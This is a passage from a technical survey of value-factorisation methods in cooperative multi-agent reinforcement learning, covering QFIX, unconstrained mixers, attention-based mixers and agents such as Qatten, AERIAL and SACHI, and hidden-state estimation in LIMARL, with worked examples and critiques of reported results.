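Baisero and colleagues asked what a mixer needs at a minimum to be IGM-complete. Their answer follows from the advantage form of IGM, in which the joint advantage is zero exactly when every agent's advantage is zero. Write u_i for agent i's advantage, and choose any function f of the advantages that is zero when they are all zero and negative otherwise, such as their sum. The mixer is then

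Q(h, a) = w(h, a) × f(u_1, …, u_N) + b(h),

where w is any positive function and b is any function of the joint history.

This form always satisfies IGM. If every agent takes one of its best actions, f is zero and the joint value is b(h). If any agent does not, f is negative and w is positive, so the joint value is below b(h).

It can also represent every joint value that satisfies IGM:

1. Take any such joint value Q and the utilities that go with it, and set b(h) to the highest value of Q at h.
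2. For a joint action in which some agent's advantage is negative, f is negative. By IGM, the joint advantage A(h, a) is negative too.
3. Set w(h, a) = A(h, a) / f(u_1, …, u_N). A ratio of two negative numbers is positive, as the formula requires, and w × f + b is then exactly Q(h, a).
4. For a joint action in which every agent's advantage is zero, f is zero and, by IGM, so is A(h, a). Any positive w gives the right value, b(h).

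A two-action version of the earlier game illustrates the construction. The payoff is 8 if both agents choose A, 0 if both choose B and −12 if they choose differently. Each agent's advantage is 0 for A and −1 for B, f is the sum of the advantages, and b is 8.

| Joint action | f | w | w × f + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 0 | any positive number | 8 |
| (A, B) | −1 | 20 | −12 |
| (B, A) | −1 | 20 | −12 |
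| (B, B) | −2 | 4 | 0 |

Neither VDN nor QMIX can fit this table exactly.

QFIX applies this formula to an existing mixer by using that mixer's joint advantage as f. QFIX-sum builds on VDN and QFIX-mono on QMIX. QFIX-lin gives each agent its own weight, as QPLEX does. Baisero and colleagues got better results from an additive form, Q+FIX, which keeps the original mixer's output and adds a correction:

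Q(h, a) = Q_old(h, a) + w(h, a) × A_old(h, a) + b(h), with w > −1.

It can represent the same joint values, but the learner can start close to VDN or QMIX and make small adjustments.

Q+FIX also treats A_old as a constant when it computes gradients, so the agents' networks learn only through Q_old. Baisero and colleagues report that this helps considerably. They do not fully understand why, but they suspect that the correction otherwise interferes with the agents' gradients, and the two-action game supports this. Suppose both agents start by ranking B first, and training samples all joint actions equally. IGM then forces the estimate for (B, B) to be at least as high as that for (A, A), so the closest fit gives both 4. In QFIX-sum, this fit brings w close to zero for (A, A), which blocks nearly all of the gradient that would raise the utilities for A. In Q+FIX-sum, the full error reaches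 both agents. The payoff of 8 raises their utilities for A and the payoff of 0 lowers those for B, until the ranking flips and the fit becomes exact.

The same mechanism causes trouble when agents cannot see enough. In the prize game, if agent 1 ranks the left box first, the closest fit is the same as QMIX's, and its errors when the prize is on the right push agent 1 towards the right box. Once agent 1 prefers that box, the errors when the prize is on the left push it back. No ranking lets the joint value fit in this game, so the method keeps revising the ranking. As with QTRAN, agent 1 never settles, at least if w and b adapt quickly to its utilities. VDN learns the average values, 6 and 4, and opens the left box.

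Baisero and colleagues tested Q+FIX on SMACv2, a harder version of SMAC with randomly chosen units, in nine scenarios that combined three StarCraft races with teams of 5, 10 and 20. They trained each method five times per scenario for 10 million steps. VDN was not competitive, but Q+FIX-sum raised it to about the level of QPLEX. QMIX sometimes learned quickly at first but ended below the best methods in six of the nine scenarios. QPLEX did very well in four, fell behind in three and was unstable in the other two. Over all 45 runs per method, the Q+FIX versions finished slightly ahead of QPLEX.

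They did so with much smaller mixers, apart from Q+FIX-mono, whose size grows quickly with the team. For the Protoss race, the mixers had these numbers of adjustable parameters:

| Mixer | 5 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 38,000 | 83,000 | 201,000 |
| QPLEX | 135,000 | 326,000 | 882,000 |
| Q+FIX-sum | 20,000 | 50,000 | 138,000 |
| Q+FIX-mono | 54,000 | 180,000 | 743,000 |
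| Q+FIX-lin | 21,000 | 51,000 | 140,000 |

Q+FIX-sum gives VDN a weight on its advantages and an offset that depends on the state. The gain over VDN cannot come from having a larger mixer than QMIX, since Q+FIX-sum's mixer is smaller, or from IGM-completeness, since the tests used weights that depended only on the state. Fixing the weight at zero would leave only the offset and show how much of the gain comes from repairing offsets alone.

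A second test, on the cooking game Overcooked, separates the two kinds of loss more clearly because both agents see everything. Any improvement must therefore come from a lower factorisation loss or from better learning in general. Q+FIX-mono did best in three difficult kitchens, with 20 runs for each method. Baisero and colleagues did not include QPLEX in this test.

### Mixers without constraints

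Hu and colleagues question whether a mixer has to guarantee IGM. They removed the absolute values from QMIX's weights, so a higher agent utility can lower the joint value. Such a mixer can fit the payoffs perfectly even when the agents' utilities are highest for the wrong actions. They argue that training will move away from these solutions by itself, provided the agents mostly take their greedy actions while they learn.

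They analyse a game with one state and a fixed payoff y(a) for each joint action. The loss is

L(q) = Σ_a μ(a; q) × ( y(a) − Q(a; q) )²,

where q lists all the agents' utilities and μ(a; q) is the probability that the agents play a. Better-ranked actions are more likely, so changing the utilities also changes which errors count most. Hu and colleagues claim that a perfect fit with the wrong greedy actions is an unstable saddle point, a place where the loss is level but falls away in some direction. According to their theorem, the curvature in the direction that favours the best joint action a* is roughly

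−(2/τ) × [ y(a*) − y(ā) ],

where τ is smaller the more greedily the agents act. This is negative whenever ā is not the best joint action.

The theorem cannot be correct. Probabilities and squares are never negative, so L is never negative either, and any point where L is zero is a minimum from which the loss cannot fall in any direction. Differentiating L twice leads to the same conclusion. Every term that contains a derivative of μ also contains an error y(a) − Q(a; q), and all the errors are zero at a perfect fit. The remaining term is 2 × Σ_a μ(a; q) × (slope of Q in the chosen direction)², which is never negative.

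In a one-agent example of this problem, action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0, but the agent's utilities are 0 for A and 1 for B. A mixer that computes 1 minus the utility predicts both rewards exactly. The prediction error is then zero however often the agent explores, so its utilities don't change and it keeps choosing B.

Training may still avoid such solutions. With mostly greedy exploration, the unconstrained mixer learned both of Hu and colleagues' three-by-three payoff tables exactly, and the agents found the best joint action in each. Since a perfect fit is stable whether or not the ranking is right, whatever favours the right ranking must act earlier, while the errors are still large. The mixer's random starting weights and the order in which the agents try actions could both matter. Repeating the experiment from many starting points, including some with deliberately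 reversed utilities, would show how reliably training finds the right ranking.

In the larger tests, QMIX without its monotonicity constraint did very poorly on the SMAC map 3s5z_vs_3s6z. The version that did well also used a different learning target and added a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The new target used the value of the joint action the team actually took next, rather than the maximum over joint actions, which could no longer be found from the agents' separate choices. With both changes, the method beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three SMAC maps and three football tasks, with five runs each, but had no advantage over QMIX on two other maps. Adding either change to ordinary QMIX did not consistently help, so removing the constraint probably does contribute, but only in combination with these changes.

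The analysis does not cover aliased states because it considers only one state. It also assumes a unique best joint action that the agents' utilities can always select. Hu and colleagues leave the extension to Dec-POMDPs open. They suggest averaging the curvature over states, provided the solution satisfies IGM in every state the team visits, but no utilities meet that condition in the prize game.

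An unconstrained mixer that receives the state can still fit the prize game perfectly. If agent 1's utilities are 1 for the left box and 0 for the right, the mixer multiplies the chosen box's utility, x, by 10 when the prize is on the left and computes 10 × (1 − x) when it is on the right. If the utilities are the other way round, the mixer swaps the two formulas. Agent 1 earns 6 on average with the first solution and 4 with the second, but both have zero error, so the loss does not favour the first.

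## Corrections that use attention

Attention is a network operation that combines several inputs, weighting each by a learned relevance score. The problems it can correct in value factorisation depend on where it is used. In the mixer, attention changes how the agents' utilities combine into a joint value, but the mixer is used only during training and the agents observe no more than before. In an agent's own network, attention can change which action the agent selects. If it also covers teammates' observations, it can supply information the agent lacks, but the agents must then share those observations during play.

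### Queries, keys and weights

Attention starts from a query, a vector that encodes what is currently relevant, and a set of items, each with a key and a value. An item's score is the dot product of the query and its key. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Learned matrices produce the queries, keys and values from the network's inputs.

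Suppose that a version of Fetch has three agents, and that the mixer attends to their utilities. The first entry of an agent's key is 1 if the agent is next to a waiting item, and the second is 1 if it is carrying one. (In a trained network, the entries rarely have such a simple meaning.) If the state produces the query (2, 1), the weights are:

| Agent | Key | Score | e to the score | Weight | Utility |
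|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 2 |

The output is 0.665 × 3 + 0.245 × 1 + 0.090 × 2 = 2.42. If the query in another state is (0, 2), the same keys give weights of 0.107, 0.787 and 0.107, and the same utilities combine to 1.32.

Most implementations divide the scores by the square root of the key's dimension, so that high-dimensional vectors do not lead to nearly all the weight falling on one item. They also run several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. In self-attention, every item also supplies a query, so three agents produce three outputs, each a different mixture of the three values. A transformer stacks self-attention layers with ordinary network layers between them.

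### Qatten

Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Qatten*, put attention in the mixer. The query comes from the global state. Each key comes from the part of the state that describes one agent, such as its position, health and unit type. The joint value is

Q(h, s, a) = c(s) + Σ_m w_m(s) × Σ_i λ_im(s) × Q_i(h_i, a_i),

where λ_im is the weight of agent i in head m, w_m is the weight of that head, and c is an offset. Qatten has four heads. The basic version fixes every w_m at 1, and a second version, for the hardest maps, uses the absolute values of a network's outputs.

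Adding up the heads gives each agent a single weight, β_i(s) = Σ_m w_m(s) × λ_im(s), which is never negative. If agent i switches from action b_i to action a_i while its teammates' actions stay the same, the joint value changes by

β_i(s) × [ Q_i(h_i, a_i) − Q_i(h_i, b_i) ].

The state can shrink or enlarge this difference but cannot reverse its sign. Qatten therefore satisfies IGM in the same way as QMIX and has the same difficulty with the prize game. When the prize is on the right, the mixer can move nearly all the weight from agent 1 to agent 2, which makes the estimates for the two boxes nearly equal but cannot make the right box look better than the left one.

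Yang and colleagues justify the weighted sum with an expansion around the best joint action. A general joint value can contain products of utilities, such as Q_1 × Q_2. Let M_1 and M_2 be the utilities of the agents' best actions, and let d_1 and d_2 be the amounts by which the chosen actions fall short of them. Then

Q_1 × Q_2 = (M_1 − d_1) × (M_2 − d_2) = M_2 × Q_1 + M_1 × Q_2 − M_1 × M_2 + d_1 × d_2.

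Apart from the last term, this is a weighted sum of the utilities plus a constant. If actions are continuous, each utility is flat at its peak, so a small step away from the best action causes a shortfall proportional to the square of the step. The product of two shortfalls is then negligible. With M_1 = 4, M_2 = 3 and utilities of 3.9 and 2.8, the product of the utilities is 10.92, and the weighted sum plus the constant is 10.90. The same argument applies to products of more utilities, and Qatten assigns its heads to products of different orders.

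The expansion is of little use for StarCraft, where an agent chooses between separate actions, such as which enemy to attack, and switching between them is not a small step. In the same example, utilities of 1 and 0 give a product of 0 but a weighted sum of −9. The theorem also allows negative weights, which softmax cannot produce.

In any single state, Qatten adds the agents' values using fixed weights, so it cannot represent some payoff tables that QMIX can. Like VDN, it cannot fit the better table in QMIX's two-step game. If training samples all joint actions equally, its closest fit values the payoff of 8 at 6.5, so the team would choose the other table and earn 7.

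Qatten nevertheless did at least as well as QMIX on all eleven SMAC maps that Yang and colleagues tested. The table gives the median percentage of battles won on the harder six, over five runs of about 2 million steps:

| Map | Qatten | QMIX | VDN | Independent learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 74 | 63 | 63 | 49 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 96 | 85 | 87 | 43 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 65 | 45 | 19 | 2 |
| bane_vs_bane | 97 | 62 | 90 | 97 |
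| MMM2 | 79 | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the result on bane_vs_bane to the team's four Banelings, which explode on contact and largely decide the battle. Attention can concentrate on these four among the 24 agents. But independent learners, which have no mixer, won just as often, and QTRAN won every battle, so the map shows a weakness of QMIX more than a strength of attention.

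In the version for MMM2, Yang and colleagues added each agent's utility to its key, so the weights depend on the utilities and a higher utility can lower the joint value. For example, suppose each agent's score equals its utility, and two agents have utilities of 0 and 3. The softmax weights are 0.047 and 0.953, and the output is 2.86. If the first utility rises to 1, that agent's weight rises to 0.119 and the output falls to 2.76. The mixer therefore no longer guarantees IGM, although the team still won 79% of its battles.

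Later methods reuse the formula. QPLEX builds on it, as *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes.

### Language models that choose whom to talk to

*Learning Who Talks to Whom* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies Qatten's formula to teams of language models. Its method, ACTS, keeps the language model fixed and trains a small controller for each of three agents with different roles. In every round, each controller picks a mode of communication: send to everyone, send to selected partners, receive from everyone, receive from selected partners, work alone, or switch off. The team's reward is its task score minus a penalty for the text that the models process.

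The mixer differs from Qatten's in its keys. An agent's key encodes its memory and role, and also which agents it currently receives messages from and sends them to. The query still comes from the global state, and the weights are still non-negative. Li and colleagues prove that the agents' separately best modes form a best joint choice, provided that the current message network is held fixed while the choices are compared. They also point out that the agents' weights add up to the sum of the head weights, so the mixer can give one agent more credit only by giving the others less or by raising the team's total. This applies to Qatten too.

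A second attention operation selects the partners during play. Each controller computes its utilities from its own memory plus a weighted sum of all the other agents' memories, so it needs data from every teammate in every round, even those it exchanges no messages with. Li and colleagues call this decentralised execution, but it is decentralised only in that each controller picks its own mode. Sharing memories is easy when all the agents run on one system, as language models often do.

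Across nine benchmarks of coding, general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, ACTS averaged 75.0% with the model GPT-OSS-120B and 69.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Agent Q-Mix, an earlier method with a QMIX mixer, averaged 71.8% and 63.2%, and used more text. On GPT-OSS-120B, ACTS led by one problem out of 30 in each of three mathematics contests.

Li and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the mixer, because replacing it with QMIX's lowered the averages to 71.83% and 63.24%. Those averages are the same as Agent Q-Mix's, although the altered system should still have had learned partners and role information. If the ablation reuses Agent Q-Mix's scores, the drop reflects all the differences between the two methods, not only the mixer. The other ablations are easier to interpret. Replacing learned partners with fixed ones lowered the averages to 72.5% and 66.1%, and removing the role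 information lowered them to 73.4% and 67.1%.

### TransMix

*Transformer-based Value Function Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft* (Khan, Ahmed and Sukthankar, 2022) presents TransMix, which also puts a transformer in the mixer. Each agent has an ordinary recurrent network and acts only on its local history. During training, the transformer derives a query from the global state, multiplies it with the transformed utilities to get a key, and multiplies the key with the agents' transformed memories. Further layers turn the result into a joint value.

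Khan and colleagues say that TransMix keeps the team's choices consistent with the agents', but they describe no constraint that ensures this. The architecture allows the weights on the agents' utilities to be negative. TransMix therefore resembles the unconstrained mixers of the previous section, which can fit the prize game perfectly with either ranking of the boxes.

On six SMAC maps that Khan and colleagues class as hard, TransMix had a higher median win rate than QMIX on all six and than QPLEX on five. On 5m_vs_6m, its median was 77.4%, against 69.2% for QMIX and 73.4% for QPLEX. It did poorly on the hardest maps. Khan and colleagues do not report the spread over their five runs, so it is hard to tell whether the smaller leads over QPLEX, of one or two points, are due to chance.

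A further test added random noise to the global state while training TransMix, QMIX and QPLEX, to simulate the fog of war. On the map 3s5z, TransMix fell from 96.7% to 84.2%, QMIX from 88.3% to 65.8% and QPLEX from 95.9% to 72.6%. However, fog of war hides things from the agents, whereas this noise affected only the mixer and left the agents' own observations intact. The test shows that TransMix's training depends less on an accurate state than that of the other two methods, perhaps because its mixer also receives the agents' memories.

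### AERIAL: attention over the agents' memories

An earlier section raised the question of whether the mixer should receive the agents' histories instead of the state. Phan, Ritz and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability*, tested this with a method called AERIAL. At each step of training it works as follows:

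1. Each agent's recurrent network updates its memory, a vector of 64 numbers, and outputs the agent's utilities.
2. The program copies all the memories and blocks the gradient through the copies, so that only the utilities train the agents' networks.
3. A self-attention layer with four heads combines the memories. The new vector for agent i in one head is Σ_j softmax_j( q_i · k_j / √64 ) × v_j, where q, k and v are the queries, keys and values computed from the memories.
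4. The program adds up the heads and passes the result through three ordinary layers. This summary then replaces the global state as the input to QMIX's hypernetworks.

The mixer's weights remain non-negative, so IGM holds. The joint value now depends on the histories alone, as the original definition of IGM assumes. During play, the agents use neither the attention layer nor the mixer and need no data from each other.

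This change can repair two of the small games from the earlier sections. In the game where the two lights have gone out, the value depends on whether the agents remember the same colour. The memories contain that information but the state does not, so the mixer can now learn the right offset. In the prize variant where neither agent sees the prize, the memories contain nothing about its position, so the mixer can fit only the average payoffs. Agent 1 then learns to walk away instead of gambling on the left box.

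AERIAL does not help in the original prize game because agent 2 sees the prize, so its memory gives the mixer the prize's position just as the state would. The mixer again values the game at 8, when the team can earn only 6.

#### The argument from noisy observations

Phan and colleagues use Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem, to support their argument. A tiger waits behind the left or the right door with equal probability. Each of two agents can listen or open a door. Each agent that listens loses the team 1 point and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. If both agents open the same door, the team receives 20 points, or −50 if the tiger is behind it. If they open different doors, the team loses 100 points. If one agent opens a door while the other listens, the team receives 9 points, or −101 if the tiger is behind that door. Opening any door ends the episode.

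Suppose the tiger is on the right, both agents have listened once, and one step remains. Agent 1 heard the tiger on the left and agent 2 heard it on the right. A value function that uses the state values opening the left door together at 20 points. But the two signals cancel out, so given only the histories, opening either door together is worth (20 − 50)/2 = −15, and listening again is worth −2. Phan and colleagues conclude that methods with access to the state will be too optimistic.

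This conclusion does not follow for QMIX in the way they describe, because Marchesini and colleagues prove that QMIX's training target does not assume that the agents know the state. Using the state can still do harm, as in the prize variant, depending on which joint actions the agents try.

Phan and colleagues also argue that one cannot simply give the mixer the joint history, because the value would then assume a central controller that knows all the observations. The same objection applies to AERIAL. An agent's memory is a function of its history, so all the memories together contain at most what the joint history contains. Dec-Tiger itself shows the problem. If both agents heard the tiger on the left, it is there with a probability of 0.97, and opening the right door together is worth 17.9 on average. The mixer sees that the signals agree, but neither agent does. If each agent simply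 opened the door opposite to its signal, the team would expect

0.7225 × 20 + 0.0225 × (−50) + 0.255 × (−100) = −12.2,

which is much worse than the −2 for listening. As with the two rescuers in an earlier section, no utilities can satisfy IGM at every joint history, and no summary of the memories changes that.

The stated reason for adding attention is that the agents' histories are not independent. In Dec-Tiger, each agent hears "left" half the time, but the probability that agent 1 hears "left" and agent 2 hears "right" is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, rather than the 0.25 expected under independence. However, a mixer without attention can also learn how the memories relate, because its hypernetworks receive all of them together. Attention may make the relation easier to learn.

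#### Results

Phan and colleagues compared AERIAL with a version without the attention layer, which feeds the memories straight to the hypernetworks, and with a version whose mixer receives the raw joint history together with the true state. In Dec-Tiger with four steps, the best possible average is 4.8. Over 50 runs, they found these average returns:

| Method | Average return | Typical behaviour |
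|---|---|---|
| AERIAL | about 0 | not reported |
| AERIAL without attention | about −8 | both agents listen four times |
| Raw history and state | about −15 | both open the same door at once |
| QMIX, QPLEX, Weighted QMIX, MAPPO | about −15 | both open the same door at once |

MAPPO is an actor-critic method whose critic receives the state. AERIAL's average of about 0 may not be what a typical run earned. The average would be the same if five runs in eight had reached 4.8 and the rest had only listened.

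All the methods that ended near −15 receive the state, unlike the two that did better. This is consistent with the state doing harm here. How much the memories contribute is unclear, because Phan and colleagues did not run QMIX with zeros in place of the state, and their raw-history version differs from AERIAL both in the form of the history and in receiving the state.

On the original SMAC maps, AERIAL was about as good as the methods with the state or better, except on 2c_vs_64zg. The figures are average percentages of battles won after 2 million steps:

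| Map | AERIAL | QMIX | QPLEX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 95 | 95 | 94 | 69 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 97 | 90 | 90 | 77 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 52 | 59 | 29 | 90 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 96 | 81 | 74 | 74 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 77 | 67 | 66 | 61 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 18 | 2 | 10 | 21 |

Phan and colleagues claim no general advantage from these results, but they show that a mixer can work without the state if it has the agents' memories. This agrees with Marchesini and colleagues' finding that tuned versions of QMIX and QPLEX lose little or no performance without the state.

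The advantage was clearer in MessySMAC, a version of the same maps with noisy observations and random starting positions. Over at least 20 runs per method, AERIAL had the highest win rate on all six maps. The version without attention came second on five of them, and the version with raw histories and the state came last on all six. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, only AERIAL and its version without attention made notable progress. Every method's win rate fell as Phan and colleagues increased the noise or the randomness of the start, but AERIAL's average stayed the highest.

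Most of AERIAL's improvement therefore seems not to depend on attention, at least when observations are noisy. The attention layer improves results further, but it also adds layers and parameters. Replacing it with ordinary layers of equal size would show whether this further gain comes from attention or from the added size.

AERIAL might also affect what the agents learn to remember. In the three-state game of Kharrat and colleagues, QMIX's mixer used the state to flatten its estimates in state 2, which cut off the gradient that could have taught the agents to recognise that state. AERIAL's mixer cannot do this while the agents' memories are alike in states 1 and 2. Its best estimate for (A, A) is then 1.5 in both, which is 2.5 too low in state 1 and 2.5 too high in state 2. The agents' networks can remove these errors only by remembering the previous observation. Kharrat and colleagues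 did not include AERIAL in their comparison, so this is a prediction.

### Attention over an agent's own observations

*Boosting Value Decomposition via Unit-Wise Attentive State Representation* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced UNSR, which places a transformer inside each agent. In SMAC, an agent's observation describes itself and the allies and enemies it can see. An ordinary recurrent network receives this as one long list of numbers. UNSR instead treats each unit as a separate item and adds the agent's memory from the previous step as one more. Two layers of self-attention combine the items and produce the agent's new memory and a 32-number summary, from which a further network computes the utilities.

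This attention runs during play, but it covers only what the agent has observed. It can change how the agent ranks its actions because the utilities depend on the summary. It is suited to unused information, where the agent's history contains the answer but its network fails to extract it. In the prize game with a sign, it could help agent 1 retain the prize's location, but without the sign, agent 1's history contains no information about the location.

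UNSR also has an attention mixer much like Qatten's. The mixer uses the agents' summaries in place of their unit features. Its head weights are non-negative, so it preserves each agent's ranking of its actions.

Zhao and colleagues report win rates close to 100% on most maps. On the hardest maps, they report an average improvement of almost 40% over the best existing methods. They ran each method five times. Their agents had a sight range of 6, compared with 9 in Yang and colleagues' tests, so the two papers' win rates are not directly comparable.

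Zhao and colleagues ran separate ablations on the agent's network and the mixer's inputs. The first used QMIX's mixer throughout and compared agent networks. UNSR's agents did better on three hard maps than recurrent networks of 64 or 256 units. Enlarging the recurrent network helped only slightly, so size alone does not explain the difference. UNSR's agents also beat UPDeT, an earlier transformer design. The second ablation kept UNSR's agents and changed what the mixer received about each one. Raw observations, memories alone and summaries without memory all gave lower win rates than the full summary.

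These results show that the agents' networks matter a good deal, but not why. UNSR's agents may remember more, or they may only make better use of what they currently see. The ablation removed the memory only from the mixer's input, so it does not settle the question. Testing UNSR on a game like the three-state one, where the current observation does not help agents tell two states apart, would distinguish between the two explanations.

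### SACHI: attention over teammates' observations

*SACHI* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) extends attention inside the agents to their teammates' observations. A shared network encodes every agent's current observation as a vector. Two transformer layers then update each agent's vector, using that agent's query to weight its teammates' vectors. The method adds the agent's original vector to the result to preserve its own observation, and computes the agent's utilities from the sum. During training, a QMIX mixer combines the utilities.

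Because the utilities depend on every agent's observation, they are no longer functions of local histories. Gupta and colleagues describe execution as fully decentralised and write that "no explicit inter-agent communication protocol is required at execution time". That is true only if one program runs the whole network and can read all the observations. If the agents are separate robots, each must send its vectors to the others at every step.

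SACHI supplies the missing information, while the other methods can only reduce the harm from not having it. In the prize game, agent 1 would receive what agent 2 sees, open the correct box every time and earn 10 instead of 6. SACHI would not help if neither agent saw the prize. Its agents also have no recurrent network, so agent 1 could not remember a sign from three steps ago.

Gupta and colleagues tested SACHI against twelve methods on five small tasks. In Reference, each of two agents sees only its partner's destination. In Speaker Listener, one agent sees the target and the other has to reach it. In Crypto, two agents have to exchange a message that an opponent cannot decode. In Adversary, a team has to occupy a target without revealing it to an opponent. In Disperse, the agents have to spread out over identical zones. The table shows average returns after 2 million steps, where higher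 is better. DGN and DICG also combine the agents' observations during play.

| Task | SACHI | DGN | DICG | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −25.4 | −42.0 | −35.0 | −28.8 |
| Crypto | 48.0 | 48.0 | 13.4 | −14.3 |
| Speaker Listener | −17.2 | −17.8 | −22.5 | −18.5 |
| Adversary | 85.0 | 83.5 | 36.5 | 10.5 |
| Disperse | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.36 | −2.57 |

QMIX is at a disadvantage in the comparison with SACHI because its agents have only their own observations. It still comes surprisingly close in Reference and Speaker Listener, where its agents had to learn to signal through their actions. After 10 million steps in Reference, QMIX reached −23.8 and SACHI −22.2. DGN is a fairer comparison, and SACHI has a large advantage over it only in Reference.

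In an ablation in Reference, Gupta and colleagues tested what attention contributes by replacing the transformer layers with three alternatives of the same size. Layers that ignore the teammates scored about −40, layers that add up the teammates' vectors regardless of content scored about −35, and a simpler form of attention scored about −30. The full transformer scored about −26. Access to the teammates' observations therefore added about 5 points, and weighting them by relevance added about 9 more. The scores were unstable from run to run with one attention head, the number the paper lists for its main experiments.

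### What each form of attention can correct

Attention inside an agent's network affects the agent's ranking of actions at every step of play, whereas a mixer can alter that ranking only indirectly, through the gradients it sends back during training.

| Method | What it attends to | Runs during play? | Can change an agent's ranking during play? | Kind of error it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
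| Qatten | Agents' features, given the global state | No | No | Offset and scale |
| ACTS, mixer | Agents' memories, roles and message links, given the global state | No | No | Offset and scale |
| ACTS, partner selection | All agents' memories | Yes, with teammates' data | Yes | Missing information that a teammate has |
| TransMix | Global state, utilities and memories | No | No | Offset and scale; some ranking errors, but without a guarantee of IGM |
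| AERIAL | All agents' memories | No | No | Offsets that depend on histories; bias from a hidden state that no agent knows |
| UNSR, agent network | The agent's own observation and memory | Yes, with its own data only | Yes | Unused information |
| UNSR, mixer | Agents' summaries, given the global state | No | No | Offset and scale |
| SACHI | All agents' current observations | Yes, with teammates' data | Yes | Missing information that a teammate currently sees |

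## Estimating the hidden state from local history

In the three-state game of Kharrat and colleagues, one remembered observation would have told QMIX's agents which state they were in, but training on the team's reward did not teach them to remember it. A simulator knows the true state, so a learner can also train each agent's network to predict it. The agent's utility then has an additional input:

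Q_i(h_i, a_i) → Q_i(h_i, ẑ_i, a_i),

where ẑ_i is agent i's estimate of the hidden state. AERIAL gives the mixer more information during training, whereas this estimate is available to the agent during play.

### When an estimate can help

The estimate ẑ_i is a function of h_i, so the new utility still depends only on the agent's local history and action. A monotonic mixer therefore still satisfies IGM, and the agents need no messages during play. The agents can also follow only the policies that were already available to them. An estimate can reduce factorisation loss, for instance by using information that the network had ignored, but it cannot reduce information loss.

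Suppose agent 1 in the prize game passes a sign that is correct 80% of the time. The prize is on the left with probability 0.48/0.56 = 0.86 after a sign pointing left, and on the right with probability 0.32/0.44 = 0.73 after a sign pointing right. Agent 1 should follow the sign, which earns 8 on average. No network can recover the other 2 points from this history. Without the sign, the best estimate is a 60% chance of left, and agent 1 earns 6 on average, as before.

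Communication could recover the missing points, as with SACHI, because it adds to what an agent's history contains.

### LIMARL

LIMARL, the method of Kharrat and colleagues, trains three parts in turn:

1. An encoder compresses the true state s into a vector μ of 64 numbers, and a decoder g learns to rebuild the state from a noisy copy of that vector. Together they form a variational autoencoder. A penalty keeps the encodings close to a standard normal distribution.
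2. With the encoder and decoder fixed, a recurrent network learns to predict μ from an agent's observations and previous actions. All the agents share this network.
3. With the recurrent network fixed too, the agents learn their utilities by temporal-difference learning with a monotonic mixer. Each utility receives the local history and the predicted encoding μ̂_i.

The recurrent network minimises

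‖μ̂_i − μ‖² + ‖g(ẑ_i) − s‖² + λ × (distance from a standard normal distribution),

where ẑ_i is μ̂_i plus random noise. The first term is the alignment loss, which pulls the agent's prediction towards the encoding of the true state. The second penalises errors in the rebuilt state. During play, each agent keeps the recurrent network and its utility network, and the encoder and decoder are no longer necessary.

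If a history leaves several states possible, the alignment loss is smallest when μ̂_i is the average of their encodings, weighted by probability. In the prize game, this is 0.6 times the encoding for left plus 0.4 times the encoding for right. The average may not match the encoding of any real state, but the utilities receive it as an input during training and can learn which actions work well for it.

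The alignment loss also explains why LIMARL could solve the three-state game. The encodings of states 1 and 2 differ whatever the payoffs are, so this loss stays large until the recurrent network remembers the previous observation. The mixer cannot shrink this training signal, although it can shrink the one from the reward.

As the agents improve, they reach states that were rare when the estimator was trained. LIMARL therefore tracks the estimator's recent error and retrains it when the error exceeds an earlier average by a set percentage. On the SMAC map MMM2, a 10% threshold worked better than a 5% threshold or no retraining.

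#### Results

Kharrat and colleagues compared LIMARL with seven methods on six SMAC maps and with the three races of SMACv2, using six runs of 3 million steps each. Their learning curves show LIMARL ahead overall, with the largest gains on corridor and 6h_vs_8z. They also tested its advantage over a carefully tuned QMIX on four of the maps:

| Map | p-value against tuned QMIX |
|---|---|
| corridor | 0.03 |
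| 3s_vs_5z | 0.03 |
| MMM2 | 0.07 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0.08 |

The test compares the two methods in pairs of runs. With six pairs, its two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/64, or about 0.03, even if one method does better in every pair. Six runs are therefore too few for strong evidence on any single map. Kharrat and colleagues report no such tests for SMACv2.

In an ablation on the corridor map, the agents received the encoding of the true state during play. LIMARL came close to this version's win rate, so the agents' histories probably contain most of what they need on that map. Removing any one of the three loss terms lowered the win rate. A version with the same extra network but none of these loss terms would show how much of the gain comes from the network's size.

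In a separate test, agents saw masked parts of a handwritten digit over ten steps and had to name it. With the alignment loss and no penalty on the distribution, accuracy from the predicted encodings was 68%. Without the alignment loss, it fell to 24%. Adding the penalty at a weight of 0.01 lowered accuracy from 68% to 47%, although removing the penalty hurt performance on corridor.

LIMARL estimates the whole state, including details that affect no decision. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) instead proposes estimates that are useful for each agent's own policy and filter out less informative parts of the state.

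#### What the guarantees assume

Kharrat and colleagues prove that a small error in the estimate causes only a small error in value. Let Q*_i(s, a) be the correct utility for an agent that sees the state. The proof assumes that this utility changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, and that the decoder's output changes by at most L_g per unit of distance between encodings. Then

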